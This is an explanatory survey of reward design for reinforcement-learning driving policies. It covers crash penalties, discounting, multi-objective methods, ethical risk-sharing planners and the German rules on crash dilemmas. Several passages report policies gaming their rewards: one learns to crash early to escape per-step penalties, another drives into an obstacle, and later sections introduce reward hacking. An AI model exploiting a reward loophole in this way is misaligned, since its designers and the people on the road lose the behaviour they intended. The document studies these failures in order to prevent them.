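Knox and colleagues collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including all they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined 10 in detail, dating from 2017 to 2020, and wrote to the developers for missing information. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first five is flawed, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

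| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage habits, without a safe method of shaping? | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward; none of the 8 examined in detail discussed a safety guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | Does the reward rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked crashing halfway above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | What crash rate does the reward rate as equal to staying parked? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
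| 4. Loopholes | Does the trained policy gain reward from unwanted behaviour? | No catastrophic cases; the racing policy above was a mild one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? | All 10 left out at least one outcome |
| 6. Redundant terms | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until training went well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
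| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper give the full reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending a drive? | 1 of 10 did |

The second and third checks cover nine papers because collisions appeared impossible in the tenth. One of the nine trained a car for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

Many of the failures on the second check occur because the penalty for a crash is too small relative to the reward for driving. The reward for CIRL, a 2018 method, added the car's speed in km/h to its score ten times a second and subtracted 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, a car earned 100 points in less than 0.2 seconds. The reward in the paper that introduced CARLA gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 points for maximum collision damage, which a car earned back by driving 0.02 millimetres.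 It also subtracted up to 2 points for entering the other lane, but a car that crashed after 500 metres still scored about 500 points more than a parked one.

Fixing such problems by trial and error changes the task to suit the training algorithm. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 92% of 24 expert practitioners used trial and error for their most recent reward function. In experiments on the same food-and-water problem, a reward that worked best with one training set-up could be inferior with another. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate in two cases: when tuning a separate shaping reward, and when a policy's behaviour changes the designers' view of what they want.

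### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

The third check uses the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre and loses C points per crash. If it averages D kilometres between crashes, it earns D − C points over that distance, while a parked car gets 0. The two tie when D = C, so driving earns more only if the car crashes less than once every C kilometres.

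For other reward functions, Knox and colleagues compare three drives: a safe arrival, a crash halfway and staying parked. If p is the share of trips that end in a safe arrival, driving and parking tie when

p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked).

Rearranging this gives the number of safe trips per crash at the tie:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(parked)].

For the earlier 10 km trip with a penalty of 100, the three returns are 10, −95 and 0. The tie is at 95/10 = 9.5 safe trips per crash, or 95 km of safe trips. Adding the 5 km driven before the crash gives 100 km, which matches the simple rule.

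Only two of the nine reward functions ranked the parked car above the certain crash. One, from a study of turning at intersections, gave 1 point for getting through and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2-second step. A successful turn scored 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Driving therefore scored higher on average than waiting if the car completed more than about five turns per crash (9.1/1.8).

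The other, from the LeTS-Drive project, subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second. On a 40-metre route, arriving scored −31, waiting −120 and crashing about −2,342. (The paper prints −516 for the crash, but its formula and final answer both match −2,342.) Driving and waiting score the same at 25 safe trips per crash, or about one crash per kilometre.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crash rates for US drivers. They estimated the rate for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the rate for sober ones by 37. Even the LeTS-Drive reward, the strictest of the nine, ranked driving above parking when the car crashed at up to 2,000 times that rate. This figure implies that the drunk teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. The comparison is rough because the test routes were short and difficult. A good driver would also crash more often per kilometre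 there than on ordinary roads, but probably not thousands of times more often.

Newer work still uses similar numbers. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked scores 0 and we ignore the smaller rewards along the way, a car that hits five vehicles for every two arrivals scores the same as one that stays parked. The method also controls risk separately, so this calculation may not reflect how its policy drives.

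An indifference point marks the worst driving that still ranks above parking. It doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash, because training continues to favour fewer crashes beyond that point. But the same penalty also determines how much crash risk a given amount of progress is worth. With C = 100, a manoeuvre that gains 1 km is worth a 1% risk of a crash.

With a heavy crash penalty, the policy may learn not to move at all. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies given −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise ended up at almost zero speed, although this was because nothing rewarded progress. Another reward in the paper did include progress, but its large safety penalties often made the policy overly cautious.

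Knox and colleagues reply that developers can solve this in the training method, without changing what the reward specifies. Developers can begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use shaping openly and carefully. They can also start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. A policy that crashes every 10 km scores higher by staying parked if the penalty is above 10. Training could therefore start with a penalty of 5 and move to 500 once the car manages 1,000 km between crashes. A single fixed penalty would not work, because one low enough for a beginner is too low for the finished car. *MILER* also uses milder penalties early in training. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a policy can learn from a reward that passes their first three checks.

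### Pricing scrapes and deaths

US roads have recently had a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, or roughly one per 140 million km. If a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre, it needs a penalty of about 140 million points per death for driving to score higher than parking only when the car is safer than this.

The same penalty is far too large for a scrape. Suppose a good driver scrapes the car once every 100,000 km. At 140 million points per scrape, the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 1,400 on average, so the best policy is to stay parked. If the designers instead choose a penalty of 100,000 for every collision, driving ties with parking at one scrape per 100,000 km, but it also ties at one death per 100,000 km, which is 1,400 times the current US rate. The penalty therefore has to depend on how serious the crash is.

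Abouelazm and colleagues find that most safety rewards in their review use a flat penalty, so a low-speed bump is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Some designs vary the penalty with the type of road user hit or with the damage, which is easy to read off in a simulator but very difficult to calculate on a real road. Others vary it with the car's speed, but their formulas differ widely. The LeTS-Drive formula penalizes a collision at 50 km/h about 80 times as much as one at 5 km/h. Sisask and colleagues make the penalty proportional to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed, so the penalty for the faster crash is only about twice as large.

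The car's own speed can also be a poor measure of how severe a crash is. A car travelling at 110 km/h that touches the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of 4 km/h would incur a very large penalty under the LeTS-Drive formula, although the impact is mild. *How to Brake?* (2025), which trains a policy for emergency braking between two other vehicles, bases the penalty on relative speed instead.

Another way to set the penalty is to express every outcome in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life, which converts small changes in the risk of death into dollars, at $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1, the reward for driving and the penalty for deaths cancel out at one death per 11.6 million km, about 12 times the current US rate. The trained car could still be much safer than that, since every death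 it avoids is worth 11.6 million points. But the penalty would not by itself rule out a car more dangerous than human drivers, even though governments already use this price for road safety.

Very large penalties are also hard to learn from. At an average of 30 km/h, Gigaflow's 42 years of driving per hour cover about 11 million km. A policy as safe as the US average would cause one death about every 13 hours of training. Nearly every batch of training data would contain no deaths, and an occasional batch would contain a reward of −140 million. Knox's slides describe a related problem with clipping, in which the training code limits every reward to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 shrinks to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

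### Distant crashes and drives that end early

Discounting shrinks distant penalties as well as distant rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a crash one minute away has a weight of 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.0024, so a penalty of 1,000 counts as 2.4 points. CIRL used a factor of 0.9 with the same step length. A crash five seconds away has a weight of 0.005, so the penalty of 100 counts as half a point, while driving at 60 km/h for the next tenth of a second earns 60 points.

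If the risk is spread evenly along the road, discounting doesn't change the indifference point, because it reduces the weight of future progress and future crashes equally. Discounting causes harm when the gain comes first and the danger later. For example, a policy might gain points immediately by speeding up on a clear road, then reach a blind bend 30 seconds later with too little room to stop. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, that delay removes about 95% of the crash penalty. The penalty shrinks much less when the crash comes within a second or two of the decision.

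The rules for ending a drive can distort the reward even more. *Reward Redesign*, the documentation of a small project on ring-road traffic, describes a policy that lost about 0.5 points per step for deviating from the ideal speed and spacing, or about 2,500 points over a full drive of 5,000 steps. The penalty for a collision was 1 point, and the collision ended the drive. Crashing at step 100 therefore avoided a further loss of more than 2,400 points, so the policy learned to crash early.

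In general, a car scores higher by crashing if the penalty is smaller than the expected loss over the rest of the drive. According to the project's documentation, no fixed penalty is a robust fix, because the necessary size depends on the length of the drive and the scale of the rewards. Discounting, however, limits how large the penalty needs to be. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of 0.5 points per step adds up to at most 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 points, however long the drive, so a penalty above 50 would remove the incentive to crash as long as the loss per step stayed at 0.5 or less.

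The project's proposed solution was to turn the costs into a score between 0 and 1 for each step, with 0 for a crash. A car that crashes then loses all the points it could still have earned. According to Knox's slides, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if all possible drives from a given state have the same length. If a crash can end a drive early, the constant changes the value of continuing to drive.

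*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) offers some evidence that losing future rewards can be enough to deter crashes. Its policy learned to drive safely with a crash penalty of 0 when rewards lay between 0 and 1 and stopped after a collision. But the car then loses less reward the later it crashes, and it would lose almost none by hitting a pedestrian ten metres before the destination. Positive rewards at every step can also discourage the car from arriving, because arrival ends the drive too. The reward for reaching the destination therefore has to exceed what the car could earn by driving around.

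A car can face a similar choice without any quirk in the simulator. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that is stuck behind a stationary obstacle and loses points for not making progress. If the car waits long enough, it loses more points than the collision penalty would take away, so driving into the obstacle gives the higher return.

### Alternatives to a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, enough progress can make up for any amount of danger. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares many other ways of stating a goal and finds none that is both more expressive than all the rest and easy to optimise.

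One modest change is to multiply the terms. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for lane position, speed, comfort and other qualities. Most of these factors range from 0.1 to 1, but comfort ranges from 0.5 to 1. Progress of 0.8 with a lane factor of 0.9 and a comfort factor of 0.5 gives 0.36. A stationary car makes no progress, so it gets 0 however smooth and well centred it is. A collision replaces the whole return for that 3.2-second stretch with −5.

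A hard constraint separates safety from the reward. The designers ask for as much progress as possible, subject to a limit such as one crash per million km. A common training method, based on a Lagrange multiplier, raises the crash penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is well below. The designers choose a crash rate, which they can compare with human driving, and the algorithm finds the penalty. The limit usually applies to the average over many drives, so it does not rule out a crash on any particular drive, and the algorithm still needs enough data to estimate the crash rate. A constraint also can't fix a badly designed reward. In the ring-road project, this method failed while the reward deducted points at every step and worked only after the redesign.

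Risk-sensitive objectives give more weight to the worst drives. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5% is the average return over the worst 5% of drives. Suppose a hasty policy scores 11 on 99 drives out of 100 and −90 on the other, while a careful one always scores 9.5. The hasty policy has the higher mean, 9.99, but its worst five drives average −9.2, compared with 9.5 for the careful one. For rare crashes, CVaR at 5% multiplies their weight by 20, which is far too little to correct a penalty that is thousands of times too small.

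A priority order compares options on the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. If safety comes first, applying the order strictly can keep the car from moving, because standing still is nearly always slightly safer. Designers therefore treat two options as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance. Rulebooks, which Abouelazm and colleagues recommend in their review, also let designers leave two objectives unranked relative to each other.

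Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, tested a priority order at simulated intersections without traffic lights. Safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) came first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. For each possible action, their network predicts a range of returns on each objective, from the worst cases to the best. It then scores the action by how far its return at each percentile falls short of the best that any available action offers at that percentile.

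Suppose the safety scores are 0 for braking, −0.1 for edging forward and −0.9 for driving on. With a tolerance of 0.2, the car treats the first two as equally safe and rules out driving on. If they also tie on risk and lane keeping, the car edges forward because that makes more progress. With no tolerance, it would brake.

The researchers trained each method three times and ran each policy three times on three intersections not used in training. The weighted sum used the same five objectives, with weights from earlier work. Traffic density is the number of road users as a share of the maximum.

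| Method | Collisions, density 0.5 | Collisions, density 0.75 | Collisions, density 1.0 | Success, density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 24.8% | 47.2% | 53.8% | 43.4% |
| Weighted sum, several networks' outputs combined | 27.2% | 45.1% | 48.5% | 49.8% |
| Separate predictions per objective, averaged | 40.3% | 61.7% | 60.4% | 39.1% |
| Priority order using CVaR, tolerance 0.4 | 44.8% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
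| Priority order using mean and variance, tolerance 0.4 | 33.3% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 36.5% |
| Priority order using the whole range, tolerance 0.4 | 21.7% | 40.3% | 51.2% | 45.5% |
| Priority order using the whole range, tolerance 0.2 | 17.5% | 31.4% | 35.3% | 63.7% |

The version with the lower tolerance beat the weighted sum at every traffic density, and its results varied much less between runs. Much of the gain in dense traffic depended on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.4, the collision rate at full density was only slightly below the weighted sum's, and the difference was within the variation between runs. The tolerance sets how much safety the car may give up for progress, so designers still have to choose a number that partly takes the place of a crash penalty.

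The study used CVaR only to compare actions within a priority order, so its poor results for CVaR do not show whether risk-sensitive objectives work in general. They also do not rule out a better-tuned weighted sum. When the researchers applied the order while driving but not during training, with a tolerance of 0.2, collisions at full density fell slightly further, to 33.5%, but success also fell, to 61.2%. Even this version, the safest, crashed in about a third of its drives through dense traffic, although it ranked safety first.

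## Dividing risk between people when a crash cannot be avoided

People often ask whom a self-driving car will hit when it cannot avoid everyone. The question adapts the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person on another track. In the car version, the brakes fail and the car either hits the people ahead or swerves into someone else.

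A learned policy usually contains no explicit rule for dividing risk between people. The policy of Sisask and colleagues, for example, chooses its acceleration and steering in an emergency just as it does on an empty road, and no line of its code compares the people in its path. Designers still influence how such a policy divides risk, even if they never consider the question, because its choices depend partly on the penalties they set and partly on which emergencies came up in training. Cornelisse and colleagues subtract 1 point for any collision, so their reward gives a policy no reason to hit a parked van instead of a cyclist. If simulated cyclists never fall over, a policy gets no practice at avoiding one who does, and it may respond to her as it learned to respond to a very slow vehicle.

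### One emergency under three rules

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a self-driving car on a narrow street, too close for the car to stop. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left towards an oncoming car, or swerve right into an empty parked lorry. Each car has one person in it. The numbers in the table are invented. Expected harm is the chance of a collision multiplied by the chance that the collision seriously injures the person.

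| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Chance of serious injury in that collision | Expected harm: occupant | Expected harm: cyclist | Expected harm: oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 20% | 50% for the cyclist | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Swerve left | 30% | 15% for each driver or occupant | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Swerve right | 80% | 10% for the occupant | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

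With a flat penalty of 100 points per collision, the car loses 20 points on average by braking, 30 by swerving left and 80 by swerving right. It therefore brakes, which puts all the risk on the cyclist, even though no one specified that cyclists matter less.

If the car minimises total expected harm, it swerves right, towards the lorry. A collision is then four times as likely as it would be if the car braked, but a seat belt and an airbag protect the occupant.

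If the car protects whoever faces the worst risk, it compares the highest individual figure for each manoeuvre, which is 0.10 for braking, 0.045 for swerving left and 0.08 for swerving right. It swerves left because that figure is the lowest. The total harm is slightly higher than with the lorry, and part of it falls on an oncoming driver who was in no danger before.

Penalising the car more for hitting some victims than others also changes the result. The penalties in the previous section, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, come from Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), an earlier version of the *Ethics-Aware* paper. With those numbers, braking and swerving left both lose 3 points on average. Any larger gap between the penalties would make the car swerve left, towards the oncoming driver.

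The totals are so close that a small estimation error could also change the decision. If the occupant's chance of injury in the lorry crash were 12% instead of 10%, the total for swerving right would rise to 0.096, and swerving left would have the lowest total harm.

### Estimating harm from impact speed

A real planner has to estimate such injury risks before the impact. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, first calculate delta-v, the change in a road user's velocity at impact. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

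Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which the two approach each other, and the fraction gives A's share of the change. If a 1,500 kg car hits a fallen cyclist at 35 km/h, and she and her bicycle weigh 90 kg together, her velocity changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. In a head-on crash at 30 km/h each, two equally heavy cars both change by 30 km/h. If one weighs 1,500 kg and the other 1,000 kg, the changes are 24 and 36 km/h, so the people in the lighter car face more danger.

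An injury-risk curve then converts delta-v into a probability of serious injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)).

The constant c₀ sets how low the risk is in gentle impacts, c₁ sets how quickly it rises with delta-v, and c_area adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these values to a US government database of crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. With illustrative values of 5 for c₀, 0.15 per km/h for c₁ and 0 for c_area, the fallen cyclist has a 49% chance of serious injury. Halving her delta-v to 16.5 km/h cuts that to about 7%, so braking can prevent a serious injury even if the car still hits her.

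Crash records often lack the impact speed, so they support the link between speed and injury severity only indirectly, through speed limits. In *Severe and Fatal Cycling Crash Injury in Britain*, the odds that a cyclist's crash was severe or fatal were about the same on 30 mph roads as on 20 mph roads, but twice as high on 50 mph roads and four times as high on 70 mph roads.

The records also suggest that the formula leaves out relevant factors. *Cyclist Injury Severity in Spain* puts the risk of death or serious injury at 23.9% when a crash involves a heavy goods vehicle and 10.1% when it involves a car. Replacing the 1,500 kg car in the example with a 20-tonne lorry would raise the cyclist's delta-v by only about 6%. Other factors, such as the vehicle's shape or the type of road, probably explain most of the difference.

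Age also affects how badly a cyclist is likely to be hurt. Austrian data in *Are There Any Significant Differences in Terms of Age and Sex* show that cyclists aged 60 or over have more than twice the odds of serious injury when a car hits them. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and gender out of their risk estimate, as ethics committees recommend. The estimate will therefore tend to understate the danger to an elderly cyclist, and a car that relies on it will not give her more room on account of her age.

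### Asking the public

Even with perfect injury estimates, someone would still have to decide whether a car should minimise total harm or protect the person at greatest risk. One way to decide is to ask people. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.6 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories through an online game in ten languages.

Each session showed 13 accidents. In each one, the player decided whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and each option killed a different group of one to five characters. The game varied nine things:

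- whether the characters were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their gender
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether saving them required the car to swerve

Because the game varied these features together at random, the researchers could calculate how much each one changed a character's chance of survival. Players most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than older characters', so players saved the young about three times in four when they had to choose between the two. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly.

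Almost half a million players also answered questions about themselves. The researchers split them by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and both halves of every split had preferences in the same direction on average. Countries differed more. A group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. A group made up of Latin American countries, France and some countries with French influence had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally.

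The players were volunteers, so they do not represent their countries' populations, and the researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive. The game also showed players exactly who would die, whereas the car in the cyclist example has only probabilities. Nobody knows whether people who would save three lives over one would also accept an 80% chance of a mild crash to avoid a 20% chance of a bad one.

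Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format of the game created the apparent wish for unequal treatment. Players had to choose which group would die and could not ask the car to treat everyone equally. Someone who thinks a car should ignore age may still save the child when forced to pick. Based on several studies with a revised format, Bigman and Gray reject the conclusion that people want cars to value some human lives above others.

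### The German rules

Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, instead appointed 14 experts from fields including law, philosophy, the car industry and the church. They published 20 rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), and the government adopted a plan to implement them two months later, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Five of the rules bear directly on dividing risk:

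- Rule 5 asks for defensive driving, so that dilemmas do not arise in the first place.
- Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property.
- Rule 8 states that a choice between one life and another depends on the specific situation, and that no program can make it in an ethically unquestionable way.
- Rule 9 bans distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, although it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.
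- Rule 18 allows systems that keep learning on the road only if they meet the safety requirements and do not undermine the other rules.

Rule 9 seems to forbid and permit the same thing, since reducing the number of injuries can mean injuring one person instead of two. The commission explained that a car is programmed before anyone knows who its victims will be. If the program lowers the risk for every road user equally, even its eventual victims had an interest in it beforehand, much as people benefit from compulsory vaccination although it harms a few of them. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what to do when several people are already in danger and the car can only affect how many survive.

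The condition of equal benefit is hard to meet. A policy that minimizes total harm might often steer cars away from cyclists and into parked vehicles. That could prevent injuries overall, but someone who travels only by car would bear more risk and get little in return. The commission also held that a car's user has no duty to sacrifice their own life, but it did not say what lesser risks the user must accept.

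It is also unclear what rule 9 implies for swerving left in the example. The oncoming driver helps create the general risks of traffic by being on the road, but she plays no part in the cyclist's fall.

A learned policy can break the ban on distinguishing between people by personal features even if it is never given anyone's age or gender. A network that takes in camera images, or just the height of each object, may learn to respond differently to children. Engineers would have to test for this by replacing an adult with a child in otherwise identical simulated scenes.

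Some of the rules became law in 2021. The current text of Germany's road traffic act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), requires driverless cars to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that the law does not define those characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may consider that a pedestrian crossed illegally. They find it plausible that the law rejects weighing one life against several, but want the public sector, not companies, to settle this explicitly.

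The rules match the preferences of the Moral Machine's players on animals but not on age. Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences need not be the main guide to policy. Players also favoured executives over homeless people, and few people would defend a law that did the same on those grounds. But Awad and colleagues think regulators should still consider public preferences, because people who find a car's principles unacceptable may refuse to buy it or tolerate it on their streets, and its safety benefits would then be lost. Regulators who give children no special status should therefore expect a backlash when a car kills a child, and be prepared to explain their decision.

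The commission's reasoning gives public opinion a smaller role. It draws on human dignity and on a ruling by Germany's constitutional court that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. A survey could inform a choice between permissible policies, such as how much extra travel time to accept for a given reduction in risk, but on this view it could not make a forbidden policy acceptable.

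### Rare dilemmas and everyday risk

Many engineers and philosophers doubt that dilemmas should guide design. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* notes that the starkest dilemmas are rare and may become rarer if self-driving cars are safer overall. The German commission adds that no car yet has all the information needed to predict the consequences of a crash reliably. In the example, changing one injury estimate by two percentage points changed the decision. If a car detects the danger early enough to compare outcomes carefully, it may also have time to stop.

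Awad and colleagues reply that nobody knows how rare these situations are, because drivers who die cannot report them and survivors may not realise that they had a choice. They also argue that society should agree in advance on what a car should do, however seldom the situation arises. That is a reason to have a rule, but it does not show that engineers should spend much time on it.

Ordinary driving gives designers a more pressing reason to think about who bears risk. Suppose a car moves 20 cm to the left whenever it passes a cyclist, which lowers the chance of hitting the cyclist by 1 in 10 million and raises the chance of clipping an oncoming car by the same amount. One car will probably never have either kind of collision, but a fleet that passes 100 million cyclists a year will hit ten fewer cyclists and ten more cars. If half the collisions with cyclists cause a serious injury, and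 each of the two drivers in a collision between cars has a 5% chance of serious injury, the fleet will seriously injure five fewer cyclists and one more driver. A penalty that is the same for every collision would score the two lane positions equally.

The fleet divides risk between people at every pass, whether or not anyone designed how it does so. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), which contains the recommendations of the European Commission's expert group, treats dilemmas as an extreme case of managing such risks, according to Geisslinger and colleagues. Averages over many passes are also easier to estimate than the outcome of a single crash, although the car's injury curves and forecasts still have to be roughly right.

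### Planners with risk-sharing costs

Geisslinger and colleagues built a cost-based planner on this view, similar to the lattice planner described earlier. For each candidate trajectory, it forecasts where other road users might go, multiplies each person's chance of a collision by the expected harm, and takes the highest value over the next few seconds as that person's risk. The planner chooses a trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk only if it has no better option, so a car behind a cyclist stays there if overtaking would exceed that maximum. The researchers leave the maximum to public debate.

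The cost of a trajectory normally covers risk, comfort and progress, but only risk counts when no acceptable trajectory is left. The risk cost adds three terms:

- the average risk over everyone involved
- the average difference in risk between pairs of people, which penalises inequality
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1

The first term applies the principle of least total harm. The last differs from the earlier rule of protecting whoever faces the worst risk, because it ignores probability. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, a larger γ makes this term smaller. With equal weights, the three manoeuvres from the example get these costs:

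| Manoeuvre | Average risk | Inequality | Greatest harm | Total, γ = 1 | Total, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Swerve left | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.083 |
| Swerve right | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.090 |

The car swerves right, into the lorry, when γ = 1, and left, towards the oncoming driver, when γ = 2. The choice of γ in this case determines who is at risk, although an engineer might regard it as a technical setting.

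A further term reduces the weight on the risk of people who caused the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. If the cyclist had ridden through a red light, and the planner discounted her risk by more than 20%, a car minimising total harm would brake and take the greater chance of hitting her. (The printed formula divides the average by the number of people, but not this discount. With three people, a discount above one third would therefore make the car prefer a higher risk for her. The paper rules that out, so the division was probably left out by mistake.) Geisslinger and colleagues include the term to discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop, but they concede that the car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

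They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero with all three, so they compared the 100 highest. The risk-sharing planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated crashes, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under these two planners, though there were few crashes to compare. The other road users followed fixed paths and could not react, so the researchers did not test the responsibility term.

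Other planners use different moral theories. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023), which extends Geisslinger and colleagues' method, mentions a motorway planner that follows moral duties and another planner that applies Ethical Valence Theory, in which some road users have stronger claims on the car than others.

Li and Okhrin applied the same three cost terms to a learned policy. They trained the policy to keep the cost below a limit, using the Lagrange method described in the previous section. They trained on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, and tested on 75 others. These are the average risks at the strictest limit:

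| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Most of the improvement came from having any limit on risk. Even the policy that counted only the car's own risk was much safer for others, because avoiding a collision protects both parties. The further gain from counting everyone's risk was small compared with the variation between scenes. Training and testing used the same risk formula, so an error in the injury curve would affect both.

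In one scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The policy with the ordinary reward overtook with very little room, while the policy that considered everyone stayed behind. The ordinary reward included the higher penalty for hitting a cyclist, but apparently this did not prevent a close pass, because such passes usually end without a collision.

Li and Okhrin also found that high-risk moments were too rare for the policy to learn from them in the usual way. They made the training algorithm revisit a moment more often when the critic's estimate of the reward or the risk was far off. Without this change, the policy exceeded the limit during training, and its risk to others in the test was 0.165 instead of 0.071.

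Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for calculating every risk from the car's own information. Suppose the car overtakes another driver through her blind spot and cuts in ahead of her. The car can detect that the gap is large enough, but she cannot predict what it will do, so the manoeuvre is riskier from her perspective. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a published objection that the ethical principles in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can conflict, as they do in the example where average risk favours the lorry and equality favours the oncoming car.

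Their own planner estimates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with that road user's uncertainty about the car. They compared three versions in 683 simulated scenarios. The egoistic version minimised the car's risk, the altruistic one minimised the risk to others, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk, because it put the car in much more danger without making others consistently safer than the collective version did.

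The collective version also adjusted its driving to how well nearby drivers could predict its path. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they could predict its path well, but slowed down and took a wider gap further back when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the drivers' level of uncertainty by hand, because methods for estimating what another driver expects a car to do are still at an early stage.

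## Training on the reward and finding its loopholes

Training reinforces whatever earns reward, including behaviour that scores well for reasons nobody intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, many involving a loophole in a reward or a simulator. The accounts come from across machine learning, so the problem isn't limited to driving, although anecdotes can't show how common it is.

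### What counts as reward hacking

The informal definition of reward hacking, high reward for unwanted behaviour, is too loose to test. A car rewarded for collisions will drive terribly, but it hasn't exploited a loophole, because the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for good driving. A definition also needs a threshold, because a policy that drives only slightly less well than it could hardly counts as reward hacking.

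Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, settle both points by comparing the trained policy with a base policy, meaning some existing way of driving such as ordinary human driving. They call the reward used in training the proxy, P, and the reward that captures what the designers really want the true reward, R. The proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy:

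r = E[ (P − P̄)/σ_P × (R − R̄)/σ_R ] > 0.

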